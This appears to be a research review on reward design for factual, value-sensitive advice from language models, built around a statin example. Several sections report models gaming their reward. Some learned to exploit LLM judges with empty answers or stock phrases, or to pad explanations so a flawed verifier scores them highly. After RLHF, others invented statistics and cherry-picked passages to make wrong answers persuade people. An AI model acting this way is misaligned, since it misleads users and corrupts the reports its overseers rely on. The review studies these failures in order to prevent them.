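The clearest examples of exploitable errors come from mathematics, where a judge model compares an answer with the known solution. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges on answers that contained only a single symbol or a generic opening phrase. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these answers on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. Ordinary tests don't reveal the problem, because GPT-4o's verdicts still agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.90 in the same study. When a model trained against one of the susceptible judges, 94% of its outputs became the same stock phrase.

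A flaw in the judge isn't enough, because the model also has to stumble on it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which flaw a model will exploit first from a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts

Their runs used 256 answers per step. Suppose the model gives an empty answer 1% of the time and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. The exposure, or expected number of undeserved rewards per step, is 256 × 0.01 × 0.9, which is about 2.3. A stock phrase that the model uses 4% of the time and the judge accepts 40% of the time has an exposure of about 4.1. The model should exploit the phrase first, even though the judge rejects it more often.

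Lyu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on mathematics in 36 main runs with seven judges. The model exploited a flaw in 12 of the runs. The first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the one the judge accepted most often in only six. Overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether a judge would be exploited. On hard problems, a judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs, while the model it was fine-tuned from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in only one. Fine-tuning had made the judge better at grading ordinary answers but much more likely to accept an empty one.

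These runs exaggerate how often the problem arises naturally. The original model produced such answers only 19 times in 174,760, so Lyu and colleagues first trained it to produce them more often. Without that preparation, no exploitation appeared in 300 training steps. All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. The training method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On a hard problem, the undeserved reward may be the only one in the group, so it has a large effect.

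An empty answer would earn little from a factuality reward because it contains no claims. In Chen and colleagues' formula, both F / (T + 1) and log(1 + F) would be zero. W, the judge model's preference, is the part at risk, and a verifier that reads claims may also have flaws. A medical experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey is closer to advice. A judge model scored health answers against a list of criteria, and it credited the model with meeting more of them as training went on. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't actually meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, there was no such trend.

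### Verdicts that follow the source label

Because some sources are poor, some systems attach a reliability label to each source before the verifier reads it. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, tested how verifiers use these labels. They gave each verifier claims with evidence and labels, drawing on 1,584 claims from three datasets. They then swapped the HIGH and LOW labels and ran the verifier again, without changing the evidence text or source names.

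The verifier had to return a verdict (supported, refuted or not enough information), a confidence between 0 and 1, and a request for more evidence if it needed any. Su and colleagues wanted the labels to affect the confidence and the request, but not the verdict. In 49 of 50 comparisons, confidence fell and requests for more evidence rose when trust went down, as intended. But among cases where the verifier's confidence was at least 0.7 before or after the label changed, the label alone also altered 4–23% of verdicts for Qwen3 models and 16–50% for Veri-R1, a verifier that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning.

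For example, one claim was that ICE, the American immigration agency, had removed thousands of gang members. The evidence was two figures from the agency's website, 5,396 and 5,872. The verdict was "supported", at a confidence of 0.95, when the site was labelled HIGH, and "not enough information" when it was labelled LOW.

Most of the changes were of this kind, and abstaining when all the sources are doubtful is arguably reasonable. Su and colleagues accept that a system could work this way, and they report full reversals between "supported" and "refuted" separately. These made up 13–40% of the changes in their main test. The distinction matters less for a factuality reward that credits only supported claims, because a verdict of "not enough information" earns the model no more than a refutation. A wrong label on a medical website could therefore penalise every claim that depends on that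 site.

Su and colleagues also trained the Qwen3 verifiers themselves, rewarding them for correct verdicts and cited evidence. The reward did not refer to the labels. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of changed verdicts rose from 10.5% to 15.0% in the main test, and it also rose in all five other tests. The increase came entirely from abstentions, while reversals became rarer. Results for the 4-billion-parameter model were mixed.

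The training data may have contributed. It had only 311 claims, and the verifier was supposed to refute every claim with a LOW source. That would teach a verifier to use the labels, but it doesn't obviously explain why the trained model abstained more instead of refuting more. The runs also lasted only 25 steps and covered a single model family. Veri-R1 ran with an unfamiliar prompt format, so its figures show that the weakness exists but not how large it would be in normal use.

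### Training against a verifier with a known flaw

Researchers can rarely measure how far a verifier misleads a model, because they have no perfect verifier to compare it with. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, chose a task where they could build one. A set of access rules allows or blocks an action according to ten features, such as the user's role and the target website. The model has to explain a decision by naming the features responsible for it. The features' values can be combined in only 124,416 ways, so a program can work out exactly which features matter. The true reward is high when the explanation names those features and no others.

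They then weakened the verifier in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version. The exact verifier also scored every output, but its scores didn't affect the training. The model started with a true reward of 0.731. The table shows the main results after 150 training steps, with two figures where they ran the training twice.

| Verifier used in training | True reward at the end |
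|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the named features are enough to fix the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only that no important feature is missing | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Uses rules with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
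| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.865 |

The verifier in the second row had the most harmful flaw. If a few features are enough to determine a decision, they are still enough when irrelevant ones are added, so the model learned to pad its answers with them. In one late example it named eight features when only three mattered. At the end of the first of these runs, the flawed verifier gave the model a score of 0.940 on new cases, while the true reward had fallen to 0.667. A developer who saw only the 0.940 would think training had gone well.

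A model can exploit a similar gap in a factuality reward by adding filler claims. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend adding a precision term, which in their task penalises irrelevant features. A factual precision term wouldn't penalise filler claims, because they are true.

The verifier with a missing rule gave the model much lower scores than it deserved, but it still usually ranked better explanations above worse ones. It did little harm because GRPO-style training depends mostly on rankings within a group. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore measure selection error, the probability that a verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher. Selection error was 0.208 for the verifier that encouraged padding and 0.042 for the one with a missing rule. For a given selection error, verifiers that scored explanations too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too low.

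Using the language model as a verifier caused no measurable harm, but that was a single run, and the model's selection error was only 0.090. Identifying the features an explanation names is also much easier than checking medical claims.

The padding recurred when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and a second base model. All ten repeat runs ended with lower true reward than exact training, seven of them by more than two standard errors. The loss was 0.218 originally but between 0.017 and 0.096 in the repeats, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. These results are good evidence that this kind of flaw misleads a small model on this task, but they don't provide a figure that developers could apply elsewhere.

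### What the remedies cost

A more accurate verifier often improves training only slightly. Gupta and Joshi give the example of xVerify, which is far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker for mathematics but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. A system that combined rules with a model gained 2.3 points and took 25.7% more training time. Li and colleagues retrained judges to reject known empty answers, which reduced the average number of these answers that a judge accepted during a training run from 655 to 42. However, a new search found other empty answers that the retrained judges accepted 9–31% of the time.

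Using separate verifiers for training and evaluation can reveal when the training score has diverged from the truth. This requires a second round of checking and two verifiers with different weaknesses, which are hard to find. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey estimates that nine leading judge models together provide only about two independent votes. In another study, a model trained against a reasoning judge learned to write outputs that also fooled the judge used for evaluation.

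Human audits avoid some of these shared weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring errors on the trained model's own outputs at the start and end of training, counting wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections separately. Auditing medical claims takes people with medical knowledge. A modest random sample can also miss a rare flaw. If 1% of claims exploit one, an audit of 300 claims will contain about three examples, and the auditors may not recognise them as a pattern. Lyu and colleagues' method of estimating exposure needs only about 5% as many answers as one training run, but the auditors have to know which flaws to look for.

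Using several sources of evidence would reduce the dependence on any one website, but sources differ greatly in what they cover. In Amatya and colleagues' test, people's Wikipedia articles supported only two-fifths of the biographical claims that a web search supported. If a verifier requires both sources to agree, it will reject many true claims, and if it accepts either, the weaker source can decide the verdict. Reliability labels are meant to help, but the verifier has to use them properly. Su and colleagues trained verifiers on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped, and rewarded them for giving the same verdict both times. This doubled the number of outputs needed. It reduced changed verdicts by 7–35% in four of six tests for the smaller model and had no detectable effect on the larger one.

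Arunkumar and colleagues advise developers who can't avoid bias in a verifier to make it too strict rather than too generous. For checking claims, that favours testing whether each claim is supported. In their experiment, strictness mostly weakened the training signal, but a model that gives advice can also respond to a strict verifier by leaving things out, as in the version of the statin answer that omits muscle pain.

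## What does preference measure once the facts are checked separately?

When a verifier checks the claims in an answer, the preference reward should only need to cover the judgments that remain. For the statin answer, a rater would ask whether the recommendation suits the person who asked, whether the answer keeps to their question, and whether they could understand it and act on it. The rater would also consider how much weight the answer gives each point. An answer that spends one line on heart attacks and five on muscle pain gives a poor sense of their relative importance, even if every line is true.

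In practice, raters read the facts and the advice together, usually without knowing what the verifier found. Their score for the advice therefore includes a guess about the facts, and that guess depends partly on how confident the answer sounds.

### Raters trust a confident tone

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how much factual errors affect preference. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 texts from 1 to 5, using any criteria they liked. The texts were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. A separate group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. The researchers then estimated how much each kind lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and factual errors much less.

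In a second experiment, the researchers told models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously and hid this instruction from the raters. They also checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
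| Answer authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers had the most factual errors, but crowdworkers marked the fewest in them. They marked errors at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in authoritative answers, but at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious ones. They were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

The researchers knew what they were testing, so their labels aren't a neutral standard. The models also date from 2023, but the experiment is mainly about readers, who have presumably changed less. Ratings of overall quality also rose with perceived assertiveness (correlation 0.68). Good answers may sound more assertive, but a preference reward built on such ratings could still teach a model to sound sure of itself.

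### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on rewards that imitate human judgment, then measured how often people accepted the models' mistakes. A Llama 2 model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. Another model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one. Training raised human approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right.

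| Task | Source of the training reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Human judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | General chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | The two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model argued for its wrong answers more consistently. It sometimes invented statistics or picked out passages that seemed to support those answers, and some of its arguments contained subtle errors about cause and effect.

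These numbers need a large caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog of the ICLR machine-learning conference, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training program cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model was not given the passages, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether the answer was right.

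They then repeated the version with general chatbot preferences, using a newer Llama model that reasoned step by step and giving both models the full text. Accuracy rose from 49%, about chance, to 72%. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the other two versions. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

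Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people. They may be a better guide for training on advice, because a rater who scores the statin answer without NICE's leaflet is in much the same position as a reward model that never saw the passage.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) later found a smaller effect in the same direction. The study compared versions of two open models from successive stages of training, using other language models as raters. It looked at wrong answers to school mathematics problems that the raters had accepted when they saw the answer alone. The raters caught 72% of these errors when given an explanation from one of the models before preference training, and 60% when given one from the same model after preference training. The raters' verdicts agreed only moderately with those of 19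 students.

### Double counting

If a rater notices a factual error, the model can lose reward for it twice, once from the verifier and once from the rater. Suppose the statin answer says "seven in 100" instead of "three or four". In Chen and colleagues' formula, the number of supported claims drops from three to two, which lowers the precision term by 0.25 and the detail term by 0.29λ. If the judge also notices the error and rates the answer worse because of it, the model loses a further μ, which was meant to be the penalty for bad advice.

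For a plausible error, the model loses only the first two amounts. If the error's confident wording persuades the judge, the model may even gain μ and come out ahead. The extra penalty therefore falls mainly on errors that are easy to notice, but it can also fall on true claims that sound wrong. For example, a rater may mark an answer down for saying that most people who get muscle pain on a statin would have had it anyway.

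A developer may well want to penalize factual errors more heavily. Raising the weight on the factuality reward does this for every error the verifier finds, whereas double counting adds a penalty only for those that raters happen to notice.

### What should the rater see?

One option is to show raters the verifier's results. Zhu and colleagues tested something close to this on factual questions. They had a stronger model check each claim in an explanation and added its uncertainty about them to the text. Raters judged answers more accurately for all three models tested, by 0.026 to 0.086 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Simplifying the explanation or rewording uncertain answers to sound uncertain didn't reliably help. So raters seem to need new information about the facts more than a change in wording.

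However, showing the results probably makes double counting worse. Hosking and colleagues found that when people had just checked an answer for specific errors, their overall ratings correlated more strongly with those errors. The verifier's mistakes, such as rejecting a true claim for lack of evidence, would also count twice.

Developers could instead tell raters to assume that the facts are right. This would remove double counting if raters could do it, but Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that they might not be able to. They asked crowdworkers to judge each kind of error separately, and included some answers written for a different request. The crowdworkers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also marked them as less factual, even though being irrelevant doesn't make an answer less factual. The instruction would also lead a rater who accepts "seven in 100" to approve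 a recommendation that depends on it. Correcting the false claims before the rater sees the answer would avoid this, but the recommendation might then no longer fit the corrected facts.

Another option is to show raters only the recommendation. A confident but false statistic then couldn't influence them, but "you should take one" gives them almost nothing to assess. They would mostly reward advice they would have given themselves, and they couldn't judge whether the rest of the response was clear or balanced.

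A model can replace the rater in any of these designs, as it usually does in live training. But the model may also respond to confident wording, and it applies the same priorities to every answer.

### From the facts to the recommendation

Neither score reliably checks whether the recommendation follows from the facts in the answer and the values of the person who asked. For the statin, a little arithmetic shows what such a check would involve. Let *p* be the chance that ten years of tablets spares this person heart disease or a stroke. Let *H* be how bad they think that illness would be, and *D* how much they would mind the tablets. Leaving side effects aside, the statin is worthwhile for them if

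p × H > D

At three or four in 100, the tablets are worth taking only if the illness seems at least 25 to 33 times as bad as ten years of taking them. On these correct figures, someone who strongly dislikes daily medication and puts the ratio at 20 should decline. If the answer wrongly says seven in 100, the threshold drops to about 14, and the same person would conclude that they should accept.

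Few people could state such a ratio, but they often say something that bears on it, such as "I'd rather not take tablets every day unless it makes a big difference." An answer could give all the facts correctly and then end, "I understand that you'd prefer to avoid daily tablets. Even so, you should take one." Every factual claim would pass the verifier. Comparing the recommendation with a guideline wouldn't reveal that it overrides the person's preference without explaining why, because the guideline doesn't include what this person said. A rater might well give the answer a high score because it is clear and considerate.

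The rater could catch the problem by asking why a benefit of three or four in 100 counts as a big difference for this person. That takes effort, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators, working under time pressure, failed to catch weaker arguments than this one. A better test is to change what the person says they want, keep the medical facts the same, and see whether the recommendation changes.

### Do models change their advice when patients state preferences?

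In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) ran this test on four models with two cases based on American medical notes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no regular doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu gave each model each case 13 times, once with no stated preference and 12 times with a sentence such as "I prefer the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller." The sentences covered six topics, including risk, cost and quality of life, with two opposite views on each.

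The models gave a recommendation and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5. Eight of the 12 preferences had an expected direction. For example, a patient who puts quality of life first should get less aggressive advice.

| Model | Aggressiveness with no stated preference | Average change, in points | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.62 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.71 | 6 of 8 |
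| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.52 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.10 | 8 of 8 |

All four models reported considering the patient's values every time, as instructed. A rater who rewards an answer for mentioning the patient's wishes would have given them all full marks. Their advice differed much more. The models started from different positions, and Gemini 3 Pro's advice did not move in the expected direction for three of the eight preferences.

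It is harder to say whether the changes were too small. Basu describes them as 3% to 7% of the largest possible change, but the study's own index gives 13% to 27%. Even those figures are too low, because the index divides by four points, and a model that starts at 3 can move by only two. The average also includes four preferences, such as wanting to hear all the options, that Basu didn't expect to affect aggressiveness. Most importantly, nobody established how much the advice *should* have changed. Someone with chest discomfort may need the same urgent tests whatever they prefer.

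Basu also tried six changes to the prompt, using GPT-5.2 and the heart case. Asking the model to score each treatment against the patient's values raised the number of expected changes from four to five out of eight, as did asking it to report its own default leanings. Asking it to list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced the average change. None of the differences was statistically significant. The study does show that a model can mention a preference without acting on it, but it is best read as a pilot because it used two cases and one run per condition, and no clinician checked the models' ratings of their own advice.

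### Whose values does the score reward?

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) inferred values from decisions. They wrote 50 clinical dilemmas with the help of a language model, and two physicians reviewed each one. Every dilemma offers two medically reasonable choices that favour different values. In one, the choice is whether to protect a psychiatric patient by holding them against their will. Twelve models answered each dilemma ten times, and 25 American physicians answered each once.

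In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas, and it was no less consistent on the ones that divided physicians. Yet the models' explanations usually discussed values on both sides before favoring one.

To estimate what drove the choices, the researchers labelled how each option affects four values that medical ethics commonly uses. These are autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in their best interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public interests fairly). An option scores +1 if it promotes a value, −1 if it violates it and 0 otherwise. With Δ as the difference between the two options' scores, they fitted

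log-odds of choosing the first option = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

and converted the four weights into shares of 100%. As a group, the physicians gave autonomy 43.7%. Four models, GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro, gave it between 6.1% and 12.8%, and their overall profiles were further from the physicians' than those of 95% of individual physicians. The other eight models were within that range. Because every dilemma states what the patient or their representative wants, a low share for autonomy suggests that a model more readily recommends something else.

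The exact shares are uncertain. When other physicians relabelled the options, pairs of them agreed on 59% of labels, and only six of the 12 models kept the same top value. The ranking of models by distance from the physicians changed much less. The physicians were volunteers, mostly from academic hospitals, and the forced choice ruled out asking for more information or a second opinion. OpenAI, whose model was among the four outliers, partly funded the work. A model far from these physicians isn't necessarily wrong, since patients may not share the physicians' priorities either.

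Neither clinical study examined training, so neither shows where the models' values came from. But the standard method can turn a modest majority among raters into near-unanimous advice. Suppose 60% of raters prefer "take a statin" and 40% prefer "don't". The reward model should learn a reward difference of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. With a KL penalty of weight β, training that fully optimizes its objective multiplies the starting odds of "take a statin" over "don't" by e^(0.41/β). If both answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, and the model recommends the statin 98% of the time. It would reproduce the raters' 60–40 split only if β were 1.

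The majority's view may have little to do with the values of the person asking. Hosking and colleagues told their raters to imagine that they had sent the request themselves and to judge how happy they would be with the answer. For a question about statins, raters may then judge by their own feelings about taking tablets. If a model does the judging, its priorities replace theirs, and Chandak and colleagues' evidence suggests that a model's priorities can be both consistent and unusual. If the person who asked gave the score, it would reflect the right values, but most people can't check the facts and may prefer answers that confirm what they already believed.

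Developers could give raters the person's stated values along with the verified facts, and ask only whether the recommendation follows from them. They could also train on pairs of requests that differ only in those values, as Basu's cases do, and reward the model when its advice changes in the right direction. They would still have to decide how large the change should be, and physicians disagree about that for many medical questions.

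## How can a factuality score and a preference score be combined?

Training needs one number for each answer, or at least a decision about which of two answers is better. A developer with both a factuality score and a preference score has to decide how much a gain in one should offset a loss in the other. That decision determines whether adding a doubtful claim raises the reward, and whether good advice can make up for a wrong figure.

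### Adding the scores together

The simplest method is a weighted sum, as in the reward from Chen and colleagues:

R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

F is again the number of supported claims, and T is the total number of claims. For W, the base model writes its own answer to the question and then judges whether the trained model's answer is better. The trained model could otherwise score well by writing very little, if there were no detail term, or by reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question, if there were no judge.

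Suppose first that λ and μ are zero, and that an answer could include one more claim, which the verifier would support with probability *p*. Adding it raises T by 1 and F by *p* on average, so the expected score moves from F / (T + 1) to (F + *p*) / (T + 2). This is an improvement when

(F + p)(T + 1) > F(T + 2), which simplifies to p > F / (T + 1)

An extra claim therefore raises the expected score only if its chance of being supported is higher than the answer's current score, so the threshold is higher for better answers. It is 50% after one supported claim, 75% after three, and 90% after nine. A model that has made ten claims, each 98% likely to be supported, lowers its expected score by adding one that is 85% likely to be supported, even if that claim concerns the side effect the patient most needs to know about.

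The detail term lowers the threshold to

p > [F / (T + 1)] / [1 + λ(T + 2) · log((F + 2) / (F + 1))]

For an answer with three supported claims, the chance of support above which another claim raises the expected reward falls from 75% when λ is zero to 67% when λ is 0.1 and 35% when λ is 1. The judge's preference can lower this threshold further, because a claim that impresses the judge adds part of μ to the expected reward whether or not it is true. For the same answer, with λ at zero and μ at 0.5, a claim that makes the judge 20 percentage points more likely to prefer the answer raises the expected reward whenever its chance of support is above 25%.

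Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, use a sum with a changing list of parts. Their system, RewardAgent, computes

r = λ · (preference score) + Σ wᵢ · aᵢ

where each aᵢ comes from a program that checks one aspect of the answer. A language model reads the request and decides which checks to run. One check writes and runs short Python programs to test instructions such as length limits. The factuality check compares two answers, lists the facts on which they differ, and gathers evidence only on those. This saves searches, but if both versions of the statin answer said "seven in 100", the check would have no reason to look the figure up.

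RewardAgent chose the better of two answers 72.5% of the time, averaged across tests, compared with 56.5% for its preference model alone. Most of the gain on factual questions came from the checking procedure. When Peng and colleagues replaced this procedure with a single score from the same language model, accuracy on one factual test fell from 73.1% to 54.0%. They also trained a small model on pairs of answers chosen by a version of RewardAgent. The small model answered 54.8% of trivia questions correctly before training, 55.3% after training on these pairs, and 51.6% when the preference model alone chose the pairs. So the factuality check mainly prevented the loss of accuracy caused by training on the preference model's choices.

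### Rewarding each sentence

A single score for a long answer doesn't tell the model which sentence was wrong. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had crowdworkers mark the irrelevant parts and the false or unverifiable parts of answers, and note missing information. They trained a reward model on each kind of mark and combined the three:

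reward = 0.3 · Σ (relevance of each clause) + 0.5 · Σ (factuality of each sentence) + 0.3 · (completeness of the answer) − KL penalty

Relevance and factuality are each scored +1 or −1. The formula adds these scores instead of averaging them, so a sentence with probability *p* of passing the factuality model contributes 0.5(2*p* − 1) on average. This is positive whenever *p* is above one half, however accurate the rest of the answer is. A true but irrelevant claim can also raise the total. If the claim is a one-clause sentence, it adds 0.5 for being true and subtracts 0.3 for being irrelevant, a net gain of 0.2.

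The weights had a large effect. Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers almost 50% longer. The share of sentences that passed the factuality model rose from 76% to 86%, while the share of clauses that passed the relevance model fell from 64% to 43%. Without any relevance reward, the language model copied long stretches of the source passages.

After training with the three-part reward at its standard weights, 81.6% of sentences passed the factuality model, compared with 78.1% after ordinary preference training and 74.9% before either. People preferred the answers from the three-part reward in 30.5% of comparisons and those from ordinary preference training in 24.5%; the rest were ties. The three-part reward may have done better partly because narrow questions are easier to learn. The completeness model picked the right answer in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 57.2% for the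 overall preference model.

The task was easier than giving advice because the model received passages containing the facts it needed. The crowdworkers also marked unverifiable statements as errors, so a sentence like "you should take one" might lose 0.5 unless a passage recommended it.

### Pass or fail

Another team, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, gives no partial credit. Their reward, Binary RAR, is

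r = 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents

r = 0 otherwise

The verifier checks the whole answer against up to eight passages without extracting claims, which makes scoring two to four times faster than with VeriScore. The designers chose a binary score partly because a model can raise a continuous score by changing its style without making the answer more accurate. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a later study of long factual answers, treats this rule and the weighted sum from Chen and colleagues at Meta as the two representative reinforcement learning methods.

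Suppose an answer has probability *A* of passing and an extra claim would pass with probability *q*, independently of the rest. Adding the claim makes the probability *A* × *q*, which is never more than *A*, so no extra claim can raise the reward, however certain or useful it is. An answer of "I don't know" scores 1.

A pass-or-fail rule also works far better if it tests for contradiction rather than support. Song and colleagues found that 55% of claims were supported and under 3% were contradicted. At those rates, if verdicts were independent, an answer with ten claims would have a 0.3% chance of having every claim supported, but at least a 74% chance of having no claim contradicted.

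Binary RAR has no preference term, so only the KL penalty protects detail. At the theoretical optimum, training multiplies the odds of every passing answer against a failing one by the same factor, e^(1/β), so the relative odds of two passing answers don't change. Suppose the starting model writes a detailed answer 90% of the time and a brief one 10% of the time, and that 30% of the detailed answers and 90% of the brief ones pass. Chen, Asai and colleagues set β to 0.001 for their larger model, which at the optimum would leave practically no failing answers. The share of detailed answers would then fall from 90% to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.09), or 75%, so the model would lose some detail but wouldn't end up always saying "I don't know". Real training stops well short of this optimum, and the team also halted it if a model's score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

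The recommendation is scored the same way. "Take one" and "don't take one" both earn 1 if no document contradicts them, so the quality of the advice depends on what the starting model already tended to recommend.

A preference term could reward better advice and more detail. If it had weight μ, adding a claim would raise the expected reward when μ times the increase in the judge's chance of preferring the answer exceeded *A*(1 − *q*), where *A* is the answer's chance of passing without the claim and *q* is the claim's chance of passing. If *A* is 60% and *q* is 90%, the weighted increase must exceed 0.06.

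Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, found that simply blending a preference score with a pass-or-fail check made training unstable. They divide the answers to each problem into those that pass and those that fail, then rescale the preference scores within each group:

failing answers: from −α to α

passing answers: from 1 − β to 1 + β

Here α and β set the width of each range, and β is not the KL weight. If α + β is less than 1, every passing answer outranks every failing one, and preference decides only the order within each group. On mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check, a small model trained this way scored 66.3, compared with 57.1 with the check alone and 54.6 with preference alone. On mixed tasks, the same structure would keep two statin answers with correct facts but different recommendations from tying. But the tests covered only mathematics,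 where it is much clearer what counts as a pass.

### Sorting requests first

A request for a brief history of coffee calls for accuracy, but a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon does not. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, have the model sort requests into fact-based ones and others before any scoring. The model then writes four answers to each request, from which they build training pairs:

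every request: (answer with the better preference score, answer with the worse one)

fact-based requests, in addition: (answer with the highest factual precision, answer with the lowest)

The method discards a factual pair if the preference scores of its two answers differ by more than 0.5 on a five-point scale, so that training on the pair improves accuracy without greatly changing helpfulness. The model is trained on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

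FLAME also changes the earlier stage in which a model learns from example answers. For fact-based requests, it uses the model's own answers instead of human ones, because learning to state unfamiliar facts seems to encourage models to make up facts. In a pilot study, Lin and colleagues trained a small model to prefer biographies written with the help of retrieved documents over its own. Although the preferred biographies were more accurate, the model's factual precision fell from 35.7% to 23.5%.

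The main experiments used a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters. The table compares each version with ordinary preference training.

| Training | Wins against ordinary preference training | Factual precision on biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs only | 50.0% | 42.3% |
| Factual pairs only | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Both kinds of pair | 51.7% | 44.9% |
| Both, plus the model's own example answers (FLAME) | 51.2% | 47.9% |

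Training on factual pairs alone made the model more accurate but less helpful. FLAME gained 5.6 points of precision without becoming less helpful. When Lin and colleagues built factual pairs for every request without sorting the requests first, precision was 46.8%, but the win rate fell, also to 46.8%.

Another version of the experiment chose pairs by a weighted sum, the preference score plus five times factual precision. This produced a win rate of 50.1% and a precision of 45.1%, close to the results from separate pairs, so keeping the two scores apart made little difference here.

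Sorting whole requests is awkward when a request calls for both facts and judgment. FLAME's sorter classified a question about whether retinoids work on acne as fact-based, and a question about dicing food without cutting a finger as not fact-based. If it classified the statin question as fact-based, the fact-checker would receive the recommendation as well as the figures. Otherwise, nobody would check the figures. Lin and colleagues also tried sorting individual sentences, but precision dropped from 45.0% to 42.9% when they checked only the sentences that the model classified as factual. They suspect the classifier made too many mistakes.

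### Checklists of what a good answer contains

None of the factuality scores so far detects omissions. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with KLCF, a system that prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training. The starting model answers the question eight times, and a verifier checks every claim against Wikipedia. The checklist contains the supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant items. KLCF also uses the supported and refuted claims to train a small truthfulness model, which estimates whether a claim is true without a search.

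During training, a program marks each item on the checklist as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. The reward is

R = a · recall + b · precision + c · truthfulness + 0.1 · preference + length and format terms

recall = consistent / (consistent + contradicted + missing)

precision = consistent / (consistent + contradicted)

where truthfulness is the truthfulness model's average score for the claims in the answer, and a + b + c = 1. If muscle pain is on the checklist, a statin answer that leaves it out loses recall.

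Li and colleagues' best weights were a quarter each for recall and precision and a half for truthfulness. These weights raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on FActScore's biographies from 46.8% to 61.2%. On another test, LongFact, the model's recall rose from 0.61 to 0.78, and a judge preferred its answers to the starting model's in 94.6% of cases. When truthfulness was the only factual term, the FActScore result was higher, at 69.6%, but the judge preferred only 36.8% of the answers. With recall and precision but no truthfulness, the judge preferred 95.0% of the answers, but the FActScore result was 48.8%.

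KLCF needs no searches during training, so it computes a reward about five times as fast as VeriScore when both run in parallel. But its checklist can only contain facts that the starting model already stated. If that model never mentions a drug interaction in eight attempts, the checklist won't penalize an answer for omitting it.

Newer designs specify in advance what a good answer contains, instead of deriving it from the model's own attempts. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) combine a list of required and optional points for each question with a reward for well-supported claims. They report that, as with KLCF, strict rewards for support reduced coverage, and rewarding coverage without a constraint weakened support.

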